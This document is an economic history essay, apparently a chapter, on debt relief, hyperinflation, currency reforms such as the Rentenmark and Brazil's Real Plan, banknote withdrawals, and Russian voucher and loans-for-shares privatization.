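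The 17 percent is an estimate of spending, not of national income, and Germany had already been growing fast for several years. The agreement also didn't free money that Germany had been sending abroad. As Galofré-Vilà and colleagues explain, the terms of Marshall Plan aid had blocked creditors' claims until then, so regular payments began only after the agreement. The estimate compares what happened with a scenario in which Germany had to resume paying in full, and nobody can be sure that the creditors would have insisted on that.

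Germany paid with little strain, although critics at the time had feared that a later government would manipulate the renegotiation clauses to avoid paying. In hindsight, the terms could be called unnecessarily generous, according to a VoxEU column on the write-down. But in 1953 creditors could not know how long the boom would last, and many remembered what had followed when they demanded too much after 1919.

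### Writing debts off or putting them off

One country's recovery can't show whether debt relief generally works. Reinhart and Trebesch (2015), in *Sovereign Debt Relief and its Aftermath*, studied 48 episodes, most of them from the 1930s or from emerging economies between 1978 and 2010. In the earlier period, relief averaged 21 percent of a year's GDP, and income per head rose by 20 percent in the five years after the final settlement. In the later period, relief averaged 16 percent of GDP, and income per head rose by 11 percent over the same five years after settlement.

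Countries may grow after a settlement because creditors like to wait until a recovery has begun before they settle, not because the settlement caused the growth. Reinhart and Trebesch therefore concentrated on four occasions when many countries got relief at once, whatever their individual condition. They measured how much growth changed in the countries that got relief and subtracted the change in countries that didn't.

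| Event | Type of relief | Effect on yearly growth per head (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Hoover moratorium, 1931 | Payments on war debts suspended | +2.6, or +0.9 with a wider comparison group |
| War debt defaults, 1934 | Debts in effect written off | +4.7, or +2.2 with a wider comparison group |
| Baker plan, 1986 | More time and lower interest | −1.9, statistically no different from zero |
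| Brady plan, 1990 | Debts reduced | About +3 |

The result for 1931 disappears with small changes in method, while those for 1934 and 1990 hold up better. This fits the theory of debt overhang, because giving our firm ten more years to pay 100 makes little difference to owners who expect the lenders to take everything anyway. The market price of developing countries' loans also rose after the Brady plan was announced, although the plan meant deep losses for the banks that had made the loans. American investors had reacted similarly to the ruling of 1935.

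Countries also left the gold standard and started public works in the 1930s, so Reinhart and Trebesch say they can't assign a precise share of the growth to debt relief. But their result held when they excluded the fastest-growing countries, including Germany, which was rearming. Even after relief, income per head fell in seven of the 46 episodes with usable figures and stagnated in another. Four of the six emerging economies that performed weakly soon had another financial crisis.

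Although write-offs seem to have worked much better, Latin America waited most of a decade after the debt crisis of 1982 for the Brady plan, partly so that its lenders could build up enough equity to absorb the loss. Reinhart and Trebesch cite the economist Jeffrey Sachs, who pointed to the balance sheets of American banks. Early in the crisis, writing off the debts would have threatened the banks' solvency. By 1988 the banks were making record profits and had reduced their exposure, so forgiveness became politically possible.

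### India pays the banks

If a government repays the banks in full, it can cancel debts without waiting for the banks to recover. India did this in 2008, when it cancelled overdue farm loans at a cost of about 1.7 percent of GDP. It cancelled all the overdue debt of farmers with up to two hectares of land, and a quarter of the debt for those with more land if they repaid the rest.

*The Economic Effects of a Borrower Bailout* (Xavier Giné and Martin Kanz, 2018) compared districts where India's 2008 farm debt waiver covered a large share of bank loans with districts where it covered less. It found no effect on productivity, wages or consumption. Repayment of later loans worsened faster in the districts with more relief, and this wasn't because banks there had started to take bigger risks. Defaults also became more closely tied to the timing of elections. Farmers had apparently learned that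 politicians seeking votes might cancel their debts again, so they delayed repayment before elections.

In *What Does Debt Relief Do for Development?* (2016), Kanz compared otherwise similar households on either side of the two-hectare limit. Those whose debts the government had cancelled stayed less indebted, but they invested less, relied more on informal lenders and became less productive, apparently because they expected banks to refuse them new loans. If debt overhang had been holding them back, they should have invested more. Although Hudson and Goodhart cite this paper when they say that direct relief may still be possible in emerging economies, its results are discouraging.

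The Indian waiver differed from the Brady plan in ways that may explain the different results. A poor farmer needs a new loan every season, so the harm from losing the bank's goodwill can outweigh the benefit of having the old debt cancelled. The Brady countries regained access to capital markets, and their relief came after years of negotiation, so it was a poor model for borrowers hoping to default with few consequences.

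### Substitutes for a jubilee

Some reformers would keep cancellation but make it easier for banks to bear. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *It's Time for a Debt “Jubilee”* gives the example of a home worth $240,000 with a mortgage of $300,000. The lender would cut the mortgage by $60,000 at once but record the loss over 30 years, at $2,000 a year. In return, the lender would get a share of any gain when the owner sold the home.

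The gain-sharing makes the scheme fairer to a neighbour who borrowed less, though renters still get nothing. The accounting is more worrying. If our bank cancelled 10 million of loans under this rule, its books would show a first-year loss of a third of a million and equity of 7.7 million. In reality, it would owe 2 million more than it owned, not counting the value of its shares in future gains. The rule is easier to defend where borrowers were going to default anyway, because the bank has already lost the money and the rule only delays recording the loss.

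Hudson and Goodhart decide against cancellation itself. Besides the trouble with banks, they point out that modern governments are usually large debtors, whereas Babylonian kings were large creditors. A government that wants to relieve some people's debts without ruining its own finances has to take the money from others. The wealthy will resist, and they will have time to do so because the government must first pass a law. Hudson and Goodhart also think cancelling existing debts would be unfair to lenders who made voluntary contracts and to borrowers who have already repaid. Cancelling every mortgage would also give the largest windfalls to landlords who had bought on credit.

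They propose that the state take shares in what people buy instead of lending to them or forgiving their loans. The state would pay up to 15 percent of the price of a first home and receive the same share of the sale price when the owner sold. With a 15 percent stake, it would pay 30,000 towards a flat costing 200,000. It would receive 45,000 if the flat later sold for 300,000, but only 22,500 if it sold for 150,000. A public fund would buy stakes in small businesses, and graduates would pay a share of their income instead of a fixed student debt. Eventually, every newborn would receive some capital that they could not use until adulthood.

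These schemes would spread risk better than debt does, but people who are already in debt would get little from them. The flat's buyer would still need a mortgage for most of the price. Hudson and Goodhart concede that a public investment fund would be disastrous if it became "a rest-home for political hacks". They argue that lenders once preferred fixed debts because they couldn't tell how profitable a borrower's business was, and that better data has made this less of a problem. Their argument seems optimistic for a small firm whose owner keeps the accounts.

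The money would come mainly from a tax on the value of land, which nobody can move abroad. Hudson and Goodhart want the tax to start low and rise steadily. They expect it to lower house prices, perhaps sharply, and count that as a benefit because young people could afford to buy. But they also say that real estate absorbs about 80 percent of bank credit in many countries. If the tax lowered the price of a 200,000 flat by a fifth, an owner with a 170,000 mortgage would owe 10,000 more than the flat was worth. Starting with a low rate may not prevent this, because buyers who expect the tax to rise will offer less straight away. A land tax large enough to make housing cheap could cause some of the same bank losses that rule out a jubilee.

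## Replacing a failed currency: removing zeros, restoring trust and seizing banknotes

Hudson and Goodhart thought a modern government could not cancel most debts without bankrupting its banks. Inflation can wipe out debts without bankrupting the banks, because it shrinks the real value of what banks owe depositors along with what borrowers owe banks, but it ruins the depositors. By the time a government issues a new currency after a hyperinflation, old savings and debts are worth so little that the exchange rate between old and new money hardly matters to savers or borrowers.

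The usual threshold for hyperinflation is a price rise of 50 percent a month, which multiplies prices about 130-fold in a year. The economist Phillip Cagan chose that figure in 1956 but later decided there was no natural threshold, as Franco (2024) recounts in *The real plan thirty years later*. Gustavo Franco worked on Brazil's 1994 currency reform and later ran the country's central bank.

Germany's inflation after the First World War shows when savers lose their money. The table uses wholesale prices reproduced in *The Ends of Four Big Inflations* (Sargent, 1982) to track the real value of a 10,000-mark deposit, ignoring interest.

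| Date | What 10,000 marks could buy, in marks of July 1914 |
|---|---|
| July 1914 | 10,000 |
| January 1920 | 786 |
| January 1922 | 270 |
| January 1923 | 3.55 |
| July 1923 | 0.13 |
| November 1923 | 0.00000001 |

The saver's deposit had lost 97 percent of its value by January 1922, well before the worst of the hyperinflation. When the government replaced the currency in November 1923, at a trillion old marks to one new one, the deposit converted into a millionth of a pfennig. It would have taken a rate millions of times more generous to make a difference. Savers recovered a fraction of their losses only through the revaluation of 1925.

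### Why prices keep rising after the zeros go

Removing zeros from a currency changes neither real wealth nor the cause of the inflation. Suppose a government spends 100 billion a month, collects 60 billion in taxes and prints the other 40 billion. If people hold 100 billion in money, the money stock grows by 40 percent that month, and prices tend to rise with it. If the government removes three zeros, it spends 100 million, collects 60 million and prints 40 million. People then hold 100 million, so the money stock still grows by 40 percent.

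In practice, inflation usually speeds up. People try to get rid of money that is losing value, so it changes hands faster and prices rise faster than the money supply. According to Sargent's figures, the number of German marks in circulation rose 5,748-fold between January 1922 and August 1923, while wholesale prices rose 25,723-fold. Taxes also lose value between assessment and payment, which widens the deficit and leads the state to print more money.

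Brazil made the cosmetic change of removing three zeros from its currency four times, in 1967, 1986, 1989 and 1993. The cruzeiro real, introduced in 1993, lasted eleven months, during which prices rose by an average of 34 percent a month. Franco still defends such changes as a convenience. Without them, one unit of the new currency in 1994 would have been worth 2.75 quadrillion of the cruzeiros of 1942, a number that no accounting system of the time could have handled.

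### The Rentenmark

In January 1923 French troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, to enforce reparations. The German government paid striking workers there by selling short-term treasury bills to the Reichsbank, the central bank, which printed notes to buy them. At the end of October, more than 99 percent of the notes in circulation had been issued within the previous 30 days.

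A decree of 15 October 1923 set up a second bank of issue, the Rentenbank, to issue a new currency, the Rentenmark. The decree capped the total issue at 3.2 billion Rentenmarks and lending to the government at 1.2 billion. The government was then paying for almost everything by printing money. The first notes appeared on 15 November, and the Reichsbank stopped buying treasury bills the same day. *The Daily Telegraph*'s Berlin correspondent called it a great day for Germany and perhaps for all of Europe, in a dispatch that a New Zealand newspaper ran as *A Great Day*. Civil servants could draw only a third of that week's pay in the new notes, largely because the printers were on strike.

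The government put a banker, Hjalmar Schacht, in charge of introducing the currency. In *The Stabilization of the Mark* (1927), Schacht recalls that the finance minister summoned him three days before the launch and explained that ministers were too busy to stabilize the currency alongside their other work.

The Rentenbank backed the Rentenmark with mortgages on German farms and businesses. Holders could not exchange their notes for land or gold, only for interest-bearing bonds whose value in marks followed the price of gold. Many people nevertheless believed that the land itself gave the notes their value. The authorities fixed the new mark at a trillion old ones and spent foreign reserves to hold the old mark at 4.2 trillion to the dollar. Together, the two rates made a Rentenmark worth about 24 American cents, the same as the prewar mark.

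Prices stopped rising within weeks. In December the government asked to borrow more than the lending limit allowed, and the Rentenbank refused. The state spent 669 million gold marks that month and took in 334 million. In January it spent 396 million and took in 521 million. It had raised taxes and decreed the dismissal of a quarter of its employees, and the railways alone shed 180,000 people over two years. The Allies suspended reparations payments and later agreed to an easier schedule.

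### Did people believe the new budget or the new money?

Sargent concludes that the budget ended the inflation and calls the change of unit cosmetic. In his view, a government's money and bonds have value because people expect it to collect enough in future taxes to honour them. A month of restraint changes little if everyone expects the government to resume printing money. But when a government commits itself to a different way of setting deficits, and people believe it, they stop expecting inflation and stop building it into prices and wages. In the early 1980s this argument challenged a widely cited estimate that lowering American inflation by one percentage point would reduce output by 220 billion dollars, nearly a tenth of the economy.

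Austria provides better evidence for this than Germany, because its inflation stopped more than a year before it introduced a new currency unit. In late August 1922 the League of Nations began serious talks about rescuing Austria's finances in return for strict budget control. The crown stopped falling almost at once, before the terms were public, and retail prices fell by 13 percent between September and December. The quantity of banknotes tripled between August and December, but the extra notes did not push up prices because people who had been avoiding crowns were willing to hold them again.

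Critics dispute how little harm was done by ending these inflations. Garber (1981), in *Transition from Inflation to Price Stability*, argues that the harm in Germany came about eighteen months after the reform, just beyond the period on which Sargent concentrated. During the inflation the state had subsidized heavy industry with printed money. When the subsidy stopped, workers and capital had to move to other industries. The share of industrial workers who made capital goods fell from 73.5 percent in 1923 to 68.7 percent a year later, and plants closed. Garber finds that people already believed in the stable mark by then, so belief alone did not prevent the losses. The production figures in Sargent's own chapter also show a dip, from 90 in 1925 to 86 in 1926, before output recovered to 111. Production was lowest in 1923, at 54, when inflation peaked and the French were in the Ruhr.

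Wicker's *Terminating Hyperinflation in the Dismembered Habsburg Monarchy* (1986) estimates monthly unemployment in three of Sargent's other cases. Unemployment peaked at nearly 13 percent in Poland, 12 percent or more in Hungary and 7 percent in Austria. So the evidence supports Sargent's account of what stops a hyperinflation much better than his claim that stopping one does little economic harm.

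The timing is also puzzling, because in December 1923 the German government was still spending twice what it collected. Either people foresaw January's surplus or something else was holding the currency up. Franco (1987), in *The Rentenmark “Miracle”*, doubts that the famous cap on Rentenmarks explains it. The old marks remained legal, had a fixed rate against the Rentenmark and had no cap of their own, so the cap did not really limit the money supply. By then, Germans were also widely using foreign cash, along with notes from towns, states and utilities whose value followed the price of rye, coal or gold. He estimates that ordinary paper marks made up only about 7 percent of the money in use by 15 November. People readily accepted the Rentenmark because it looked like one more stable-valued note, and pegging the old mark to it stopped the old mark's fall as well. Dornbusch, in *Stopping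 Hyperinflation*, also finds the episode more accidental than the classic accounts suggest, and stresses the very high interest rates that wiped out people betting against the mark.

These explanations are compatible. The peg and the high interest rates could give the government a few weeks, but they would have failed if it had started printing money again in January.

### Brazil freezes its prices

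Brazil's inflation lasted much longer than Germany's. It averaged more than 100 percent a year between 1980 and 1994, according to *The Monetary and Fiscal History of Brazil, 1960–2016* (Ayres, Garcia and colleagues, 2019). Brazilians coped through indexation, raising wages, rents and taxes automatically in line with past inflation. Many Brazilian economists came to think inflation continued mainly because everyone was catching up with last month's inflation.

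If that were the whole explanation, the government could end inflation by ordering everyone to stop raising prices and wages at the same time. President José Sarney tried this on 28 February 1986. He froze prices, wages and the exchange rate, and replaced the cruzeiro with the cruzado, removing three zeros. Inflation had been roughly 350 percent a year (Bresser Pereira, 1987, *Inertial Inflation and the Cruzado Plan*).

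When a freeze begins, people are at different points in the cycle of raises. Suppose prices rise by 10 percent a month and every worker gets a raise every six months that restores their real wage to 100. A worker who got a raise yesterday earns 100, while one whose raise is due tomorrow earns the equivalent of 56. The Cruzado Plan dealt with this by setting wages at their average real value over the previous six months, plus 8 percent. It did much less to adjust prices, so a shopkeeper who had been about to raise them had to keep selling at a loss or stop selling.

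Debtors were also at risk, because ending inflation can transfer wealth from them to lenders. Someone who had borrowed 100 for a month and promised to repay 115, because both sides expected prices to rise by about 15 percent, would owe a ruinous 15 percent a month in real interest if prices stood still. The government published a table that reduced such payments for each day that passed.

The freeze was very popular. Wages had gone up and prices had not, so people bought more, and supermarket shelves emptied. Cardoso and Fishlow fault the plan for paying too little attention to excess demand and the budget. Franco adds that its popularity left politicians with no reason to do anything unpleasant afterwards. Within a year inflation was higher than before the freeze. Governments tried freezes again in 1987, 1989, 1990 and 1991, and each collapsed. In 1990 President Fernando Collor also blocked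 bank balances above a set amount, and savers waited until 1992 to get all their money back. Prices still rose by an average of 19 percent a month over the life of the currency he introduced. Franco thinks the blocked accounts contributed to Collor's impeachment.

### Moving the contracts before the money

The Real Plan of 1994 reversed the order and introduced the new notes last. Its designers first had to deal with a budget that only inflation made affordable. Bacha (2024), in *Antecedents of the Real Plan*, estimates that in the early 1990s Congress authorized spending of about 26 percent of national income while federal taxes brought in 17 percent. Congress set the spending in nominal terms, and prices rose before ministries spent the money, so its real value shrank to about 20 percent of national income. The government covered the remaining 3 percent by printing money. Taxes kept their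 value because the state adjusted them daily for inflation. If inflation had stopped and nothing else had changed, the deficit would have grown to the full 9 percent.

In February 1994 Congress therefore passed a constitutional amendment that cut mandatory spending by a fifth and lowered the year's planned deficit from 6.6 percent of national income to 1.1 percent.

Even a balanced budget would have worked slowly by itself, because most Brazilian money earned interest that compensated for expected inflation. Bacha's model shows why. Let π be inflation, e the inflation that people expect, h the share of government money and debt that pays interest, d the deficit in real terms and b the amount of such money that people want to hold in real terms. Then

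π = d/b + h × e

In Brazil h was about 0.92. If people expect last month's inflation to continue and the deficit falls to zero, each month's inflation is 92 percent of the previous month's. Starting from 40 percent a month, inflation would still be 24 percent a month after six months and 15 percent after a year, and voters would probably have lost patience by then. If contracts instead follow current inflation, e equals π and the equation becomes π = d/(b(1 − h)). With no deficit, inflation falls to zero immediately.

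Brazil made contracts follow current inflation with a unit of account called the URV, or unit of real value, which had no notes or coins. The central bank set the URV's price in cruzeiros reais every day to keep pace with inflation, starting at the price of one US dollar on 1 March. From that day the law restated wages in URVs, using their average real value over the previous four months so that no wage was fixed at a high or low point in the cycle. Residential rents and school fees followed the same procedure. Buyers and sellers converted most other contracts voluntarily over the next four months. They still paid in cruzeiros reais, at the day's rate.

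| Date | Price of 1 URV | Wage of 200 URVs | Rent of 50 URVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1994 | 647.50 cruzeiros reais | 129,500 cruzeiros reais | 32,375 cruzeiros reais |
| 30 June 1994 | 2,750 cruzeiros reais | 550,000 cruzeiros reais | 137,500 cruzeiros reais |
| 1 July 1994 | 1 real | 200 reais | 50 reais |

The wage and the rent more than quadrupled in cruzeiros reais but did not change in URVs, and people got used to stable prices. New contracts in URVs also did not need to include a guess about future inflation, so lenders would not get a windfall when inflation ended. On 1 July the central bank issued the URV as banknotes and renamed it the real. A contract for 50 URVs became one for 50 reais, and the old notes converted at 2,750 cruzeiros reais to one real.

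The designers decided against letting people pay with the new unit from the start because of what had happened in Germany in 1923, Greece in 1944 and Hungary in 1946. In each case, a better currency circulated beside the old one, and people abandoned the old one so fast that its collapse accelerated sharply. Hungarian prices rose by more than 40 quadrillion percent in July 1946 alone.

At the start of July, the central bank set an interest rate of 8 percent a month and let the currency float. The real was soon worth more than the dollar, which Franco thinks did more than anything else to convince people. By August, 75 percent of Brazilians supported the plan, and in October Fernando Henrique Cardoso, who had launched it as finance minister, won the presidency. Inflation averaged 7.3 percent a year from 1994 to the end of 2023.

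Bacha writes that Brazil lost the budget improvement over the next four years and restored discipline only in 1999, after the government had to let the real fall. In between, a strong currency and high interest rates kept inflation low. This does not fit well with a strict reading of Sargent, though people may have expected the reforms to come eventually. Relatively few people had a grievance about the conversion, since the plan did not take depositors' savings or cut workers' real wages on any large scale. Its designers called the conversion voluntary, which was true of most contracts but not of wages.

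### Thirty-nine zeros

Zimbabwe and Venezuela changed their units while their governments went on printing.

| Country and date | Zeros removed |
|---|---|
| Zimbabwe, August 2006 | 3 |
| Zimbabwe, August 2008 | 10 |
| Zimbabwe, February 2009 | 12 |
| Venezuela, January 2008 | 3 |
| Venezuela, August 2018 | 5 |
| Venezuela, October 2021 | 6 |

Zimbabwe removed 25 zeros from its currency in two and a half years. The last change came weeks after the central bank had issued a note for 100 trillion dollars. People ignored the change because the government had just allowed them to use foreign money, and they switched to the American dollar and the South African rand. Inflation ended almost immediately, since the government could not print either currency. Savers lost almost everything, and in 2015 the central bank closed the old accounts by paying 5 American dollars for any balance of up to 175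 quadrillion Zimbabwe dollars.

The government soon began creating money again by paying its bills with bank balances that it called dollars but did not fully back with real ones. From 2016 it also issued notes that were supposedly worth the same as American dollars. In February 2019 it admitted that the local dollars were worth less and set an opening rate of 2.5 to one American dollar. Someone with 1,000 dollars in the bank in January had the equivalent of 400 American dollars in February and about 60 by the end of the year. Depositors suffered more from this conversion than from any removal of zeros, because their money still had value when it was converted.

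In April 2024 Zimbabwe launched another currency, the ZiG (short for Zimbabwe Gold), at about 2,500 old Zimbabwean dollars each. The central bank backed it with gold and foreign currency and valued it at 13.56 to the American dollar. That September it devalued the ZiG by 43 percent. It then kept interest rates at 35 percent and money scarce, and the official exchange rate steadied at around 26. In January 2026 annual inflation measured in ZiG was about 4 percent, the first single-digit figure for a Zimbabwean currency in decades. This is an improvement, but Zimbabweans still made most of their payments in American dollars, and it is easier to keep a currency stable when people need little of it. Keeping the ZiG stable will be harder if the government tries to make them use it for everything.

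Venezuela took 14 zeros off the bolívar in three changes. Its government was printing money to cover large deficits as oil income collapsed, and official inflation reached 130,000 percent in 2018, the year of the second change. From 2019 the government tolerated payments in dollars and restrained its printing for a time, which slowed inflation far more than any change of unit had, but the bolívar kept losing value. A dollar cost about 4 bolívares when the third new version appeared in October 2021 and about 300 by the end of 2025.

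### Banknotes with a deadline

Some governments have used an exchange of notes to take money away from people. They announced without warning that certain notes would soon be worthless, and they limited how much each person could exchange. Anyone with more than the limit lost the rest. Franco includes in this group the 24 European reforms after the Second World War, including West Germany's in 1948. Three later cases had different rules and very different results.

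| | Soviet Union, January 1991 | North Korea, November 2009 | India, November 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes affected | 50 and 100 roubles, about a third of cash | All | 500 and 1,000 rupees, 86 percent of cash |
| Time to exchange | 3 days | About a week | Just over 7 weeks |
| Main limit | 1,000 roubles per worker | 100,000 won per household at first | 4,000 rupees a day in new notes, but no general limit on deposits |

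On the evening of 22 January 1991, the Soviet government announced on television that 50- and 100-rouble notes would cease to be legal tender at midnight. Workers could exchange up to 1,000 roubles, about three months' pay, and pensioners only 200. People with more had to persuade a commission that they had come by it honestly. The government also limited withdrawals from savings accounts to 500 roubles a month. It said the measure was aimed at speculators and smuggled cash.

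Soviet citizens, like Germans before 1948, had piled up money they could not spend, and the exchange removed little of it. The usual estimate is about 14 billion roubles, a tenth of the cash in circulation. The government printed far more than that over the rest of the year to cover its deficit. Experienced black marketeers kept their wealth in goods or dollars, while people who had a few months' wages at home learned that the state might void their money overnight.

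Inflation wiped out the savings themselves in 1992, without any decree cancelling them. Russia freed most prices on 2 January. Prices rose about three and a half times that month and 26-fold over the year, far outpacing the interest on deposits. By December 1992, a deposit of 5,000 roubles, perhaps a year and a half's pay in early 1991, could buy only what about 190 roubles had bought a year earlier. This 96 percent loss was close to the 93.5 percent that the Allies took from West German savers. But the Allies cut savers' claims before freeing prices, so the new mark soon held its value. In Russia, the central bank kept printing money after prices were freed, so roubles that people saved during 1992 also lost their value.

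As in Germany, these figures overstate the real loss, but that made little difference to how savers felt. A 1995 Russian law recognized the lost deposits as state debt. The government has since paid partial compensation, and parliament has repeatedly postponed the rest.

North Korea went furthest. On 30 November 2009 it replaced all its banknotes, giving 1 new won for 100 old won, and let each household exchange at most 100,000 old won, worth around 30 or 40 dollars on the black market. A trader's family with a million old won received 1,000 new won for the first 100,000 and nothing for the rest. State employees kept the same wages in won, now paid in the new currency, which amounted to a hundredfold raise. The government thus destroyed savings and issued large amounts of new money at the same time, then closed private markets and banned foreign currency.

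Food disappeared from sale. Traders reported that the price of a kilogram of rice rose from around 20 new won in December to several hundred by spring. The government raised the exchange limits after protests, reopened the markets within months and, according to South Korean media, executed the official in charge. Nobody has measured the loss of output, because North Korea publishes no usable statistics. Trust in the won suffered lasting damage, and many North Koreans turned to Chinese yuan and American dollars for savings and larger purchases.

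India's withdrawal was milder, and economists were able to measure the damage. At 8:15 in the evening on 8 November 2016, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced that the two largest notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. The aims were to catch untaxed wealth, reduce corruption and remove counterfeits. Most people could deposit any amount of the old notes until 31 December, so honest savers kept the full face value of their money. But they had trouble withdrawing it. To keep the plan secret, the central bank had printed few replacement notes, and usable cash fell by 75 percent overnight. Banks limited withdrawals to 20,000 rupees (about 300 dollars) a week, and the central bank issued 21 press releases changing the rules in November alone.

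New notes reached some districts much sooner than others, more or less at random, and *Cash and the Economy*, by Chodorow-Reich, Gopinath and colleagues, uses these differences to estimate the effect of the shortage. It measures activity with a household survey of employment and with satellite images of lights at night, which also capture businesses that official statistics miss. Output in the districts with the worst shortages fell by about 4 percentage points relative to those with the mildest. Adding up the districts, the paper estimates that the shortage cut national growth in the last quarter of 2016 by at least 2 percentage points, and bank lending by about as much. Comparing districts understates the harm because a district short of cash also buys less from its neighbours. The effect faded over the following months as new notes arrived.

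The damage could have been much worse, given that the share of cash replaced differed by about 50 percentage points between the same groups of districts. People coped by using bank cards and phone payments, buying on credit from shopkeepers who knew them, or finding someone who would still take the old notes. Holders of untaxed cash were resourceful too, and 99 percent of the notes came back. Early on, many observers had expected these holders to leave a good part of their cash undeposited, which would have let the central bank write off what it owed on those notes.

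## Giving citizens shares in state property: privatization after communism

In October 1992, while inflation was wiping out Russians' savings, their government began voucher privatization, giving citizens certificates they could exchange for shares in state firms. Czechoslovakia had started a similar program a few months earlier. Because the communist state had owned nearly all industry, the Russian government could distribute shares without taxing or dispossessing many private owners. Few governments have tried to spread ownership of industry so widely or so fast, but within four years Russian incomes were among the most unequal in the industrial world.

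### What a voucher was worth

Anatoly Chubais, the head of the state property committee, ran the Russian programme. *Privatizing Russia* (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993) explains how it worked. All three economists helped with the programme and had reason to want it to look good. A decree of June 1992 turned large and medium-sized state firms into companies with shares, which the state at first owned in full. Each firm's managers and workers then chose one of three packages of cheap shares. The public could bid for typically between a fifth and a third of the firm, and the state kept the rest for later.

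Between October 1992 and January 1993, about 150 million Russians could each collect one voucher at a savings bank for 25 roubles, or 5 cents, and nearly all did. The voucher had a face value of 10,000 roubles, or $20 at that exchange rate, but the number of shares it bought depended on the auction. If a firm offered 10,000 shares and people handed in 5,000 vouchers, each voucher bought two shares. Up to June 1993, a voucher bought 1.8 shares on average, each with a book value of 1,000 roubles.

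An earlier law would have given every citizen a privatization account that nobody could trade. Chubais thought trading was essential and accepted vouchers only if people could trade them, according to The Moscow Times' *The Voucher*, which is also the source for most of the rouble prices below.

| | Roubles | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Face value, late 1992 | 10,000 | 20 |
| Market price, 22 March 1993 | 3,950 | about 6 |
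| Market price, end of June 1993 | about 10,000 | about 9 |
| Market price, early November 1993 | 27,000 | about 23 |
| Market price, 25 March 1994 | nearly 50,000 | about 28 |
| Market price, 1 June 1994 | 20,000 | about 10 |

The voucher price moved mostly with political events. It doubled after voters backed President Boris Yeltsin in a referendum in April 1993, and in June 1994, when the mayor of Moscow dropped a quarrel with Chubais's committee, it rose by nearly 16,000 roubles in a day. A family that sold its vouchers in a bad month got a fifth of what it would have got a year later.

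Chubais had said that a voucher would one day be worth two Volga cars, but in mid-1993 it was worth about a week's factory pay. According to a poll reported in The Moscow Times' *Jury Is Out On Voucher Privatization*, only 46 percent of Russians had invested their vouchers by the programme's last month, while 30 percent had sold them for cash, 12 percent had given them away and 12 percent had done nothing with them.

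Many of those who invested gave their vouchers to one of about 640 voucher funds, which promised to choose shares for them. The largest, First Voucher Fund, had 4.5 million shareholders. Its head admitted in The Moscow Times' *Voucher Funds Lost in Sell-Off Shuffle* that about 70 percent of its shares were hard to sell, so nobody could say what the fund was worth. Some investors did worse with MMM, an investment company that advertised dividends of 2,000 to 3,000 percent a year (The Moscow Times, *Will the Funds Bubble Burst*). MMM set the price of its own shares and paid earlier investors with later investors' money until it collapsed in July 1994 (Los Angeles Times, 1994).

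### Managers keep their firms

Managers and workers had a much better offer than the public. Boycko and colleagues give these figures for firms that had become companies by July 1993:

| Package | What insiders could get | Firms choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Workers got 25% free, without votes, and managers could buy 5% cheaply | 21% |
| 2 | Managers and workers together could buy 51%, with votes, at 1.7 times the book value of July 1992 | 78% |
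| 3 | Managers could buy up to 40% cheaply if they promised to keep the firm solvent | 1% |

The second package was close to a gift, even though workers nominally paid a premium over book value. Prices rose several-fold in the following year while the book value did not change. Workers could also pay in vouchers or out of the firm's own retained earnings.

In two small surveys covering 55 firms, insiders ended up with 61 to 70 percent of the shares and outside investors with 14 to 19 percent. Managers often bought more shares from their workers, sometimes with money borrowed from the firm. The managers of one Moscow hotel entered it in the auction under another name, apparently to keep other bidders away. Outsiders who bought a large stake found that managers could rig shareholder votes, refuse to record share purchases in the register, or threaten them physically at meetings.

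Boycko and colleagues defend the concessions as necessary to get anything done. Managers and workers already controlled the firms in practice, and their lobbies controlled parliament. The reformers also considered putting the shares into large mutual funds, as Poland planned to do, but feared that managers would block the plan and that politicians would end up running the funds. It is hard to know whether a tougher government could have kept more shares for the public, though the reformers lost most of their other battles in those years.

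Insider control helps explain why the shares were so cheap. In the 1993 auctions, investors valued ZIL, a truck maker with 103,000 employees and a large amount of land in Moscow, at $16 million, only about twice as much as the hotel, which had 154 employees. By June the auctions had sold roughly 3 percent of Russian industry for vouchers worth about $150 million. At that price, all of Russian industry would have been worth about $5 billion, or $33 for each of 150 million people.

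American manufacturers were worth about $100,000 per employee on the stock market, and Russian ones about $100. Russian wages were a tenth of western wages, so Boycko and colleagues reason that Russian firms should have been worth about a tenth as much per employee, which leaves a hundredfold gap. They conclude that investors expected managers, workers and the government to take about 99 percent of what outside shareholders were entitled to. A shortage of money can't explain the gap, since Russians had moved perhaps $15 billion abroad in 1992 and foreigners were free to bid.

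Selling a voucher for $6 was less foolish at the time than later share prices make it look. A pensioner with shares in a provincial tractor works could not expect a dividend, had no realistic way to sue the manager, and needed money that month. In 2005 the whole Russian stock market was worth about $549 billion, or $3,800 per person, but much of the increase came from higher oil prices and years of investment.

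Banning resale, as some proposals for AI shares would, would have stopped people from selling too cheaply. In Russia it would also have protected managers from outside investors, who could challenge them only by holding large blocks of shares and built those blocks mostly by buying up vouchers. Seven investors, apparently connected, bought 28 percent of ZIL this way, and ZIL's head then asked Yeltsin to let the government keep a veto over them.

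### Loans for shares

When the vouchers expired in mid-1994, the state still held large stakes in oil and metals companies. A year later the government badly needed money. It had budgeted for about $1.9 billion from privatization in 1995 but had raised only $36 million by September, partly because parliament had banned the sale of oil shares. The banker Vladimir Potanin suggested that banks lend the government money and hold shares in the companies as security.

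*"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (Treisman, 2010) describes how lenders bid for the right to lend to the government, with shares in state companies as collateral. Shares in 12 companies attracted bidders, who lent nearly $800 million in all. If the government did not repay by September 1996, a lender could auction the shares and keep 30 percent of any amount by which the sale price exceeded the loan. The government did not repay, and the lenders sold the shares, usually to themselves.

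The banks often ran the auctions in which they were bidding. The company that won the oil producer Yukos had the backing of Menatep, the bank that organized the sale, according to The Moscow Times' *Banks Buy Control of 2 Leading Oil Firms*. The newspaper complained in *Auctions Were Loans For Buddies* that the last sale followed a familiar pattern. Two connected companies bid slightly more than the minimum, and the organizers rejected a rival on a technicality. When the oil company Surgutneftegaz was auctioned in its remote Siberian home town, the airport closed for the day and the company's own pension fund won.

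Critics such as the economist Joseph Stiglitz accused the winners of stripping the companies and leaving them close to bankruptcy. Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but defends most of the results. Shleifer, one of the advisers on the voucher programme, had made a shorter version of the case with Treisman in 2005. In the 2010 paper Treisman compares the prices paid with what the same shares would have fetched on the Russian stock market in October 1995:

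| Company | Stake | State received ($ million) | Market value ($ million) | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yukos | 45% | 160 | 291 | 45% |
| Sibneft | 51% | 107 | 128 | 16% |
| Norilsk Nickel | 38% | 230 | 264 | 13% |
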